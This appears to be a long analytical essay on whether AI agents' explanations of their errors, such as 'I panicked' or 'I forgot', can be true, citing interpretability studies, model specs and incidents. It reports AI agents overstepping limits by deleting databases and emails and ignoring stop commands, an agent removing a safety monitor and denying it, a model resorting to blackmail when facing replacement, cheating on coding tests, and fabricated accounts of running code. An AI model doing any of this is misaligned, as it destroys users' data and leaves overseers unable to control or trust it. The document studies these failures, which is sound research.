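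Williams and Bayne's best evidence is an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and pushing it the other way made them treat true statements as false. This matters because a pattern could match the truth by coincidence and have no effect on what the model writes. Williams and Bayne also mention states that resemble intentions a little. Researchers have found compact patterns that represent a task, such as translating from English to Spanish, and can start or interrupt the task by changing them.

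In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that, to count as belief-like, a representation should be accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects and used by the model. They too treat these conditions as matters of degree. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but caution that unstable representations may not count as beliefs.

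None of this work was about an agent in the middle of a task. To show that an agent believed a file was a test copy, researchers would need to find an internal state that represented the file as one, check that this state fitted the agent's other commands, and show that changing the state changed the command. No one has published such an analysis of the Replit or PocketOS deletions. "It believed" could therefore turn out to be more or less literally true, which makes it more defensible than Pantsar and Fabry's argument about metaphors suggests.

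### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most detailed evidence for emotion words comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, without using the word for it. They used 171 emotion words, including "calm", "desperate" and "panicked", with twelve stories per emotion on each of a hundred topics. Then they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each next word, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were prominent in neutral text. They call the resulting pattern, which sets one emotion apart from the others, an emotion vector.

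The vectors responded to more than emotional words. Researchers varied the stated dose in a user's message about having taken Tylenol, leaving the rest of the message almost unchanged. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level.

The researchers then added or subtracted vectors while the model was working, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. (The final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to be useful here.) In seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the cheating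 rate was about 5% when the researchers subtracted the most "desperate" and about 70% when they added the most.

At least the general layout of the emotion vectors isn't unique to Claude. In Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

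Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, goes against Dijkstra's ban on such talk. It argues that calling the model "desperate" refers to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity" that affects behaviour, and that people who refuse to use such words are likely to miss things. It also warns against taking a model's own emotional expressions at face value, and neither the account nor the full study claims that the model feels anything.

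### Does this make "I panicked" true?

The study's "panicked" vector was active in training sessions when an interface was stuck or data seemed contradictory, and in one case when a search for a user account found nobody. Replit's agent described a very similar situation when it said that it had panicked at "empty queries". Perhaps a similar pattern was active in that agent, and perhaps it made the deletion more likely. If so, "I panicked" could be read fairly literally, to mean that a representation of panic helped to cause the command.

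The agent's sentence is still poor evidence that this happened. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, and that the model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The "panicked" vector might well be active while an agent writes "I panicked", just because the sentence is about panic. Only a measurement from the moment of the deletion would show whether it was active then. A reply's wording can also fail to reflect the active vectors. When they added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated on a programming task in calm, methodical prose.

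Panic may even be the wrong emotion to suspect. When Anthropic studied destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without being asked, vectors for positive emotions tended to be more active beforehand. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made it stop and deliberate. This was a different model from Replit's, and "desperate" had the opposite kind of effect in the tests on Sonnet 4.5, so the findings don't establish a general rule. But if an agent like this explained a deletion by saying "I panicked", it could be naming the opposite of the emotion that contributed to it, even though the explanation would sound natural to anyone who has panicked at work.

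*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a model can fail to report a state that affects its behavior. Ferrara added a direction associated with pain to the activity of three small and mid-sized open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. A simple classifier could also tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity almost perfectly. The models' reports did show some trace of sadness and fear, however. The worry about Replit's agent is the opposite, that it reported a state it didn't have, but in both cases the report is a bad guide to the state. One reason to expect this,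 according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in humans, argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that the vectors are more like learned concepts than emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. In Claude, they see only a change in what it is likely to write. They would accept that a model had emotions, even without a body or feelings, if its processing changed in similar ways. The Mythos Preview results may show a small change of this kind, since the vectors affected how much the model deliberated before acting. But the negative emotion vectors made the model deliberate more, whereas panic usually makes people deliberate less.

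Anthropic's researchers have another reason not to ban emotional wording outright. They warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them, and that it could then start hiding other things too. They didn't test this. The concern also applies mainly to what a model writes while it is working, when a phrase like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." might alert someone that it is about to cheat. A developer who asks for plain accounts of past mistakes would lose much less.

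### When an explanation is built to please

The most serious objection to this position is that developers who adopted it might make systems easier to read as minds but make their decisions less transparent. Páez distinguishes between these two goals for robots and argues that work on one tends to come at the expense of the other. His main example is AI rationalization, a technique from a 2018 paper by Upol Ehsan and colleagues. It generates the explanation a human would have given for the same action, without trying to represent how the system actually decided. Ehsan and colleagues accepted the loss of accuracy to get quick explanations that would satisfy ordinary people, and Páez comments that "we have created lying robots".

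Páez was writing about robots, before assistants like ChatGPT existed, but an assistant trained on human text can produce rationalizations without anyone designing it to. If users also rate such answers highly, developers have less reason to find out what went wrong. In his view, an interface that shows a robot's internal states as they change would be more transparent, though it would make the robot harder to see as a person. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is a readable log of its commands and what they returned.

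He doesn't reject all humanlike explanations. How much opacity people should tolerate depends on what the system is for and what could go wrong. Someone who uses a companion robot may not care how it arrives at a kind remark, but a likeable story doesn't help a developer fix a fault. In law, medicine and finance, he argues, the reasons in an explanation have to match the process that produced the decision, not just make sense and seem true. An agent with permission to delete a company's database is also a high-stakes use. If it says "I thought the folder held test data", its user needs at least the folder's name and the command it ran.

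## The middle position in developers' published rules

Developers have to choose wording while researchers still disagree, because the replies developers reward in training affect how an assistant talks about its mistakes. OpenAI has publicly defended a compromise that accepts some psychological words and avoids others. Anthropic and Microsoft have also published rules for their models. Those rules mostly cover broader matters, but some affect how an assistant should respond after a mistake such as deleting a user's files.

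### Familiar words, no inner life

Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour and policy at OpenAI, described the compromise in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She wanted ChatGPT to be approachable, and argued that familiar words like "think" and "remember" help less technical people make sense of what is happening, though she admitted that a research lab is tempted to be exact and talk about context windows instead. But she didn't want the model to imply that it had an inner life. She thought that giving it a made-up past, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion.

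Apologies are a borderline case. Jang wrote that ChatGPT might apologize for a mistake because that is part of polite conversation, though it did so "more often than intended". She also defended "I'm doing well" as small talk, writing that reminding the user each time that ChatGPT is a language model with no feelings "gets old and distracting".

Her argument is about how the words affect people, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has feelings. She thought science couldn't resolve whether a model is conscious without clear, falsifiable tests. But social scientists can study how conscious it seems to users, and developers can influence that through the examples and tone they reinforce in training. She added that a model that developers deliberately shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness. The same reasoning weakens "I panicked" as evidence, because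 a developer could train a model to write or avoid that phrase, perhaps without changing how the model handles a database.

One reader replied under the essay that OpenAI was being inconsistent. The reader argued that if the models were only mathematical functions, OpenAI had no reason to interfere with their output, and if they were capable of meaningful interaction, it should let that interaction unfold. This doesn't refute Jang's argument, since a thing with no inner life can still give people a false impression of one. The reader's stronger objection was that adults in these relationships know what they are talking to. That may be true of many people who choose a chatbot for company. But Jason Lemkin wanted to know what had happened to his database, and the word "panicked" didn't explain that, however well he understood what Replit's agent was.

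### What OpenAI's Model Spec adds

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest version on October 29, 2026. The guidance now rests on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and transparent, support people's own choices, and act with care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

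Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, an agent that deleted the wrong folder would report the command accurately, say what it had found out about the folder beforehand, and admit it if it couldn't tell why it went ahead.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains a more specific rule about memory. GPT must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. The rule comes from a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools, so OpenAI may have been thinking more of personal details than of instructions a model has lost track of. It still applies naturally to "I forgot your instruction".

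An assistant can't always tell when it has forgotten something. In the previous year's version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted that ChatGPT cuts parts of conversations that are too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. If nothing in the context window marks the gap, the model can't distinguish a lost instruction from one the user never gave. When Summer Yue asked her agent about her instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember." Under OpenAI's rule, a better answer would have been "I can't find that instruction in what I have now, but your message tells me that you gave it."

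The new Spec also has a section on human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that GPT must make its actions legible and flag evidence of misalignment, meaning signs that it is pursuing something other than what people intended. Both duties favour a report based on records. Cornelißen adds that GPT should answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, and suggests that teams check this by asking the model why it personalized an answer. But asking only produces another self-report, so a team would have to compare the explanation with what the software sent to the model.

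OpenAI has also changed how it classifies errors. In 2025 it distinguished a model that pursues the wrong objective (for example, deleting every file when the user said "clean up my desktop") from one that understands the task but carries it out badly (for example, giving an incorrect dose of a medicine). The new version puts both under failures originating with GPT. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep them separate. Many users probably would too, because "I took 'clean up' to mean 'delete'" and "I meant to move the files but ran the wrong command" call for different precautions. Jang's compromise would presumably allow both sentences, since neither mentions a feeling, but an assistant needs some evidence before it chooses between them.

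### Is "I panicked" a matter of tone?

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Context can change the defaults for tone and style without an explicit request. In OpenAI's 2025 example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing.

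When a customer has asked why the agent deleted something, "I panicked" is surely a claim about the cause, so GPT should write it only when it has grounds to think it true, unless somebody has explicitly asked for fiction. If the phrase is only tone, an upset user could prompt it just by writing in an upset way. The warmth of "I'm so sorry" is a matter of style, and the October update leaves more of that to users' preferences. But "sorry for deleting the backups" also implies that the assistant deleted them, which is true or false regardless of tone.

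Jang reported in 2025 that the Spec told models to acknowledge how complex consciousness is, point out that it has no agreed definition or test, and invite discussion. This fits a little awkwardly with her wish that the model not present itself as having feelings. A model could do both by leaving the general question open and making no casual claims about its own feelings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another relevant addition from August, a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An agent that has made a mistake may not be able to tell why, which is one limit worth being clear about.

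The Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, which may differ from how it behaves now. OpenAI usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead, and says that training can teach the wrong lesson or fail to cover unusual situations. Jang said that during her time at OpenAI, the models often just answered "no" when asked whether they were conscious, against the Spec's guidance. The models also apologised excessively, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

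### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and published a new one in January 2026. Anthropic says the document explains the values it wants Claude to embody and the reasons for them, and gives advice on difficult tradeoffs such as balancing honesty with compassion. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Character is harder than a rule to apply to a single sentence. A developer who wants to know whether GPT may say "I forgot" can start from the rule on memory, but for Claude the developer has to work out what an honest and considerate character would say, and two careful readers might disagree about that.

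Anthropic leaves the question of feelings more open than Jang did. In passages that Fortune (2026) quotes, the company is unsure whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status", and wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude's interests matter morally. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers such models "a genuinely novel kind of entity" and wants Claude to see itself neither as a science fiction robot nor as a digital human. Claude therefore shouldn't assume that human concepts fit it. This counts equally against "I panicked", which uses a ready-made human explanation, and "I am only a program and cannot panic", which treats Claude as the science fiction robot.

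Anthropic also wants Claude to own its mistakes without punishing itself for them. Fortune reports that the company says it cares about Claude's "psychological security", partly because this may affect Claude's judgment and safety. The PocketOS agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Anthropic published the constitution, did own the deletion, but "I violated every principle I was given" sounds much like self-punishment. One reply is weak evidence about Anthropic's training, especially since the agent's instructions in that session were apparently also heated in places.

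Microsoft's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, open to public consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page text from September 2026 that focuses on keeping humans in control and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The code therefore can't account for the Copilot apology that Magnus and colleagues discuss.

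Human control gives some reason to prefer one wording over another, because a person who is supposed to correct or stop an agent has to know what it has done and which instructions it can still see. But that principle hardly justifies a whole vocabulary, since a supervisor could keep control of an agent that apologized constantly.

### The same three sentences under each set of rules

None of the principles above mentions "I panicked", and Jang's examples of acceptable words don't include "forgot". Applying the principles to an assistant's explanation of an error therefore takes some inference, which is marked in the table.

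| Sentence | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I forgot your instruction" | Written: GPT must not claim to have forgotten something unless it knows this. Inferred: it needs a sign that the instruction was there and is now gone. | Inferred: acceptable if true, provided Claude doesn't suggest that it forgets as a person does. | Inferred: useful if true, because it tells a supervisor that an instruction has stopped working. |
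| "I panicked" | Written: Jang doesn't want the model to present itself as having feelings of its own. Inferred: GPT should leave this out. | Written: Claude is neither a fictional robot nor a digital human. Inferred: it would need some reason to think that the word fits. | Inferred: of little use, because it gives a supervisor nothing to check or change. |
| "I'm so sorry" | Written: apologizing is polite, but ChatGPT does it more than OpenAI intended. Inferred: once is enough. | Written: Claude should own mistakes without punishing itself. Inferred: a short apology fits and a long self-reproach doesn't. | Inferred: human control doesn't decide this either way. |

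OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over "I panicked", but less than the table suggests. Even if Claude has something like panic, honesty would still require evidence that the panic contributed to the deletion. An assistant that applied OpenAI's standard for "forgot" to "panicked" would reach the same result. The difference matters more when an assistant expresses something like an emotion during a task. Anthropic's researchers worry that training a model to suppress such expressions could teach it to hide what is going on inside, whereas Jang worries about how the expressions affect readers.

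### Does the line fall in the right place?

Jang's division between thinking words and feeling words has a reasonable basis. "Remember" has a fairly obvious counterpart in a computer, such as text in the context window or a file of notes, so a user who takes it literally may not be badly misled. It is much harder to say what "panicked" would refer to in a coding agent.

But a thinking word can be false too. If Yue was right that compaction had removed her instruction, "Yes, I remember" gave her a wrong idea of what had happened, though it contains only a word that Jang recommends. Feeling words, for their part, can carry information, as Gemini's seemed to during its Pokémon games, when someone watching might have done well to step in. The most damaging falsehoods may contain no psychological word at all. A week before the new Spec came out, Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its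 agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. (OpenAI has also experimented with training models to confess when they break instructions.)

Malle found that people give reasons for actions by citing both beliefs and desires, but Jang's division rules out the model's own desires along with its feelings. An agent could then say "I thought the folder held test data" but not "I wanted to finish the cleanup", although a developer would need to know both to predict what it might delete next. The agent could instead say "You asked me to clear out old test data, and I took this folder for test data". This gives the goal without claiming any desire, and the user can check the request in the conversation.

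The line may prevent some harms but not others. Jang was concerned about lonely or upset people who come to rely on a chatbot and withdraw from other people, and it is plausible that "I'm afraid of losing you" harms them more than "I remember" does. After an agent deletes a database, the danger is that a developer will fix the wrong problem. A false "I forgot" can cause that as easily as a false "I panicked", which could lead the developer to add an instruction about staying calm when the real problem was that the agent had permission to delete backups.

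An assistant can also imply an inner life without using an obvious feeling word. Copilot's "Your trust is important to me" doesn't mention fear or sadness, but it presents the chatbot as someone who cares about the relationship, which Jang wanted to avoid. The "sorry" in "Sorry, typo" names an emotion only in the loosest sense, and most readers will take it as they would from a stranger who bumps into them. A list of banned feeling words would flag that routine apology and miss Copilot's sentence.

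OpenAI's memory rule seems a better model for explaining errors, because it depends on whether the assistant knows that the sentence is true. It could cover "panicked", "wanted" and "misread" as easily as "forgot". But it is harder to grade, because a grader can spot a feeling word by reading the reply alone, but must also see what was in the context window to judge "I forgot your instruction".

Test scenarios make this easier because whoever writes the scenario decides what the context window contains. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The suite could include a version of Yue's inbox in which the developer gives the model an instruction, lets compaction remove it, and then asks why the model ignored it. The answer "I forgot" would pass if the summary showed that something was missing. "Yes, I remember"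 would fail, even though it sounds calmer and more cooperative than "I panicked".

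## When "forgot", "misremembered" and "lied" are true

Under OpenAI's rule, GPT may not claim to have forgotten something unless it knows that it has. Applying the rule requires a definition of forgetting for a language model, and "misremembered" and "lied" need definitions too. Whether these words are true of a person depends on what the person once knew, still knows or intends. Language models have checkable counterparts to only some of these.

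### Three ways to be dishonest about a mistake

An assistant's account of a mistake can lead the user to a false conclusion even if it is true. Suppose the PocketOS agent had written only "I deleted a staging volume". That would have been accurate, but Jer Crane would have taken it to mean that his live database was safe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Some philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement that is meant to mislead.

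An assistant can also claim more certainty than its evidence allows. "I deleted the folder because it was named 'test'" may be right, but an assistant that only inferred this from the log afterwards should say "probably". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that most tests for false answers check only whether a response is correct, not whether its certainty is justified, so a model that was confidently wrong scores the same as one that was wrong but suitably unsure.

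Psychological words are more often misleading or overstated than flatly false. "I forgot" is vague enough to fit many mistakes, but users infer from it what went wrong and what to do next.

### Sentences no machine could truthfully say

A machine can mislead people without stating anything. A household robot might close its eyes while a camera in its chest keeps recording, making its owner feel unobserved. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger have studied such designs, which they call "dishonest anthropomorphism". According to *Block that metaphor* (2018), a blog post about a privacy law conference, their draft paper offered a classification that designers could use to make household robots less harmful, and proposed the opposite, "honest anthropomorphism". *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) summarizes the dishonest kind as machines exploiting people's instinctive reactions to build false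 trust or persuade them deceptively.

The blog post treats a robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's homes. If that is right, the dishonesty is the company's, and the robot doesn't need intentions of its own. This makes the concept easier to apply to chatbots than "lying". Copilot's "Your trust is important to me" is a plausible example of it, whatever is going on inside Copilot.

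Gros and colleagues studied how much of the conversation that developers use to train chatbots would be untrue if a machine said it. They took about a hundred two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources and asked crowdworkers to rate, on a five-point scale, whether "Robot R" could truthfully give the reply. Some raters imagined a humanoid robot, and others a friendly chatbot from 2027. Raters accepted nearly every reply from conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants. They rejected about a fifth of the replies from Reddit, about a third of those from Blender, a chatbot of the time, and about half of the first-person sentences that researchers had written as personas for chatbots to adopt. Outside the booking data, the average rating was 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot, so having a body made little difference.

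These figures are rough because each exchange had only about four raters per version, and more than half of the surveys failed the quality checks. Gros and colleagues also read 215 explanations from people who had given middling or low ratings. They found 80 of them unclear. The most common reason among the rest, given in 25, was that machines can't have feelings or preferences.

The larger difficulty is that raters' votes show only how people interpret a sentence, which helps in judging what it implies but not whether it is true. Raters who see a single exchange can identify only sentences that are false whenever a chatbot writes them, such as "that movie made me cry". "I forgot your instruction" is sometimes true and sometimes false, and nobody can tell which from the sentence alone.

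### A typo in a number that never existed

Assistants sometimes explain their mistakes with sentences that could never be true. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI model. The model often described code it claimed to have run, although it had no tool for running code in these tests.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. It gave a number and said it had checked it with a program, but the number was divisible by three. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a typing mistake. Under further questioning, it said it really had generated a prime but had lost it through a clipboard glitch, and could not recover it because it had already closed the program. The MacBook Pro that Marks and colleagues mention fits the same pattern.

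"I mistyped it" implies that o3 had a correct number and miscopied it, but o3 never had a prime. People might defend the phrase as a figure of speech, as they might defend "Sorry, typo" after a command with the wrong characters in it. But a user who believed it would ask o3 to copy the number again, when the sensible response was to stop trusting o3's supposedly computed numbers.

Mechanistic wording would not have helped, since "a clipboard glitch" was as false as the claim of a typing mistake. An honest reply would have been "I didn't run any code. I wrote a number that looked plausible". Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that OpenAI's software discarded the model's reasoning between turns, so the model no longer had a record of it when a user asked how it had got the number.

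### Four situations behind "I forgot"

When an assistant ignores something a user told it, at least four different things may have happened:

- The text left the context window. The conversation grew too long, and the software cut off the oldest part without summarizing it.
- Compaction dropped the text, because the summary left this detail out.
- The text was still in the window, but the model didn't act on it.
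- Nobody stored the text where the model could find it. The user mentioned it in an earlier session, and the software saved no note.

"I forgot" fits fairly well when part of a conversation has been cut or badly summarized, because the assistant had the information and then lost it. The comparison with people is imperfect, though. Someone who has forgotten a name may recognize it on hearing it again, but a model can't recognize a sentence it has lost, because the reminder only supplies the sentence a second time.

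OpenClaw, the program that Summer Yue used, can lose details when it summarizes a long conversation. According to its current documentation, the model that writes the summary receives at most 160,000 characters of the conversation. Half of this goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages, each trimmed to 2,000 characters. The program marks each gap with the number of messages it left out and instructs the summarizer not to guess what was in them. If the summary takes too long to write, the program can continue without one and note how many older messages it removed. A note like that could give an assistant grounds for saying "I may have lost an instruction".

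If the text was still in the context window, "I forgot" is at best half true, although people do say "I forgot to call you" about a call they knew all along they had to make. OpenAI uses "remember" in a similarly loose way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long continuous runs of work, and that training them for this helped. The post doesn't distinguish instructions that were no longer in the window from instructions that the model still had but didn't follow. "I had your instruction and didn't follow it" is more alarming than "I forgot", but it is more useful to a user who has to fix something and needs to know which happened.

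When nobody stored the information, "I forgot" is false, because the model answering today never had it. Cloudflare's developer documentation distinguishes an agent's saved memory from conversation history. A user who mentioned a nut allergy on Monday may find it in Monday's history, even though the assistant suggesting recipes on Friday has no saved note of it. If the assistant says "I have no saved note about an allergy", the user would know to save one, whereas "I forgot" suggests that the user already had and that the assistant might forget again.

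A developer can tell these situations apart by comparing the full log with the text the software sent to the model at the time, but users seldom have both.

### What happened to Yue's instruction

Yue and OpenClaw gave different accounts of why the agent deleted her email. Yue blamed compaction in the post that Willison reproduced. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports the agent's reply that it remembered her instruction and had violated it.

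Yue's explanation is a reasonable inference, but she has not proved it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* says she "believes" the size of the inbox triggered compaction, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a rival theory from a user on X, who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find. She added that she might have missed one: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

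She may have been able to find out, because OpenClaw keeps the whole conversation on disk and saves each summary with it. Anyone with the files could check the summary for the instruction. If it was there, compaction wasn't the cause.

The agent's reply is harder to judge because each half is defensible. "I violated it" is true if it means only that Yue gave an order and the agent acted against it, much as a driver can break a speed limit without having seen the sign. "I remember" was loosely true when the agent wrote it, since her question had just repeated the order. It may also have been true in a stronger sense. According to OpenClaw's older documentation, the program can have the agent save lasting notes to disk before compaction, and if the agent had saved Yue's instruction there, it could have found it again later. But together, the two sentences suggest that the agent had the order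 in view while deleting her emails and went ahead anyway. If Yue is right, that is false, and the reply would mislead her as a palter does, although nobody has shown that the agent intended to.

Each explanation also calls for a different fix. If compaction lost the instruction, Yue should keep it somewhere compaction doesn't affect, such as the agent's standing instructions. The current version of OpenClaw also keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary through repeated compactions and, by default, checks summaries for unanswered requests, though older details can still be lost when space is short. If the agent had the instruction and broke it, these measures wouldn't help, and Yue would have to remove its permission to delete email. If a leftover line about being proactive was the cause, she would have to find and delete it.

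The agent's fix didn't match its explanation. It said that it had remembered the rule and violated it, but then it wrote the rule into its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Writing a rule down helps an agent that has lost its instructions, but only gives a second copy to one that had the rule in front of it and ignored it.

None of these explanations covers the messages Yue sent during the deletions. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but she had to run to her computer and kill the processes. Compaction is unlikely to have removed her messages, since OpenClaw keeps recent ones intact. Either the program hadn't yet passed them to the model, or the model received them and carried on.

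A software check that held every deletion for Yue's approval would have protected her inbox whatever the cause. As long as nobody knows which explanation is right, that kind of fix is the safest choice.

### "Misremembered", "misread" and "made up"

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that she must give 60 days' notice when the right answer is 30. If she asked about her local law without supplying a document, the assistant answered from its weights. If she pasted in a lease that says 30, the assistant misread it. If the lease doesn't mention notice, the assistant made the number up. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* draws on a standard distinction between answers that contradict a source and fabrications that nobody can verify, and adds a test of whether a model invents a value missing from the supplied document.

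"Misremembered" can only fit the answer from the weights, and only if the model once learned the notice period, because to misremember something is to recall wrongly what one once learned.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found a way to tell these apart. They asked three small open models trivia questions, such as what Greenland's national animal is. If a model consistently answered a direct question correctly, they counted it as knowing the fact. They then asked the same question in other ways to see whether the model would get it wrong. To check the classification, they altered the models' internal activity in a direction meant to bring out correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts classified as known, but less than 8% of the errors on facts classified as unknown. This is what we would expect if the models had the correct answer only for the first group.

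Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were. The combinations make "misremembered" look like one word for several different things:

| | The model was certain | The model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It had the right answer in its weights | It contradicted its own knowledge, with confidence | It failed to retrieve what it knew |
| It lacked the right answer | It guessed, or had learned something false | It guessed, with little confidence |

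"Misremembered" is accurate only for the upper row. Confident errors that contradicted what the model had learned occurred at rates of 9% to 43%, so an assistant's confidence is a poor guide to whether it had learned the answer.

A user can try a simpler version of the test by opening a new chat and asking the question again in different words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses this idea to separate errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur under every phrasing. It calls the recurring ones confabulation, which gives that word another meaning. The rewording has to be neutral, because if the tenant writes "are you sure it isn't 30?", a correct answer shows only that the assistant took the hint.

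The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An assistant that misremembers needs a document to consult, but one that misreads already has it, so the tenant should ask it to quote the clause. If it invented a clause, she should first ask whether the lease mentions notice at all. If the assistant said "I misremembered your lease", she would probably paste in the same lease again, which is the wrong remedy.

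### What would show that an assistant lied

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A lie can therefore be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The definition also means that a false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it.

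*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers now doubt that a liar must intend to deceive. Researchers who study deception in models have mostly kept that requirement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, requires both a deliberate attempt to deceive and a belief that the model itself considers false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists jokes, metaphors, fiction, role play and error as ways of saying something false without lying, and the last two are the most serious alternatives to "lied" when the speaker is an assistant.

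Read strictly, the definition may exclude chatbots altogether, since it requires intentions that they may not have. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem by leaving intention out. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence for what it believes:

- Something in the context window clearly shows it, such as the result of a command.
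- The model says one thing under pressure and the opposite when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model must have absorbed the fact to do well in its training.

A contradicting log is the most useful of these for ordinary mistakes. For example, OpenAI's agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If the command was still in its context window, the denial was a knowing falsehood by this definition. Written reasoning also counts, because Hollinsworth and colleagues treat it as part of the context, not the answer.

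The Replit case is less clear. Windows Central writes that the agent tried to cover its tracks by hiding and lying, and Jason Lemkin did get a false answer when he asked about a rollback. Showing that this answer was a lie would take evidence such as a message in the session confirming that a rollback would restore the data. Without such evidence, a developer could give the same model the session with the customer's angry messages removed and ask again. If the model then said that a rollback would work, the customer's anger had probably changed its answer, but if it gave the same false answer, it was probably just wrong.

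Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a reason to be careful with this comparison. They found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so the model may be honest in both settings even though its answers conflict. An angry customer who insists that the data is gone forever might have that effect. The objection is weak when the model's answer conflicts with the log, because the log is the same in both settings.

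Evidence from inside a model could help when the words alone can't settle the matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained one of them to have it, so only that model's denial was false. With the reasoning left out, the transcripts looked the same, but a classifier that read the models' internal activity still told them apart. Given one false and one honest denial, it would rate the false one as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. An earlier study in the same kind of setting had found such classifiers ineffective.

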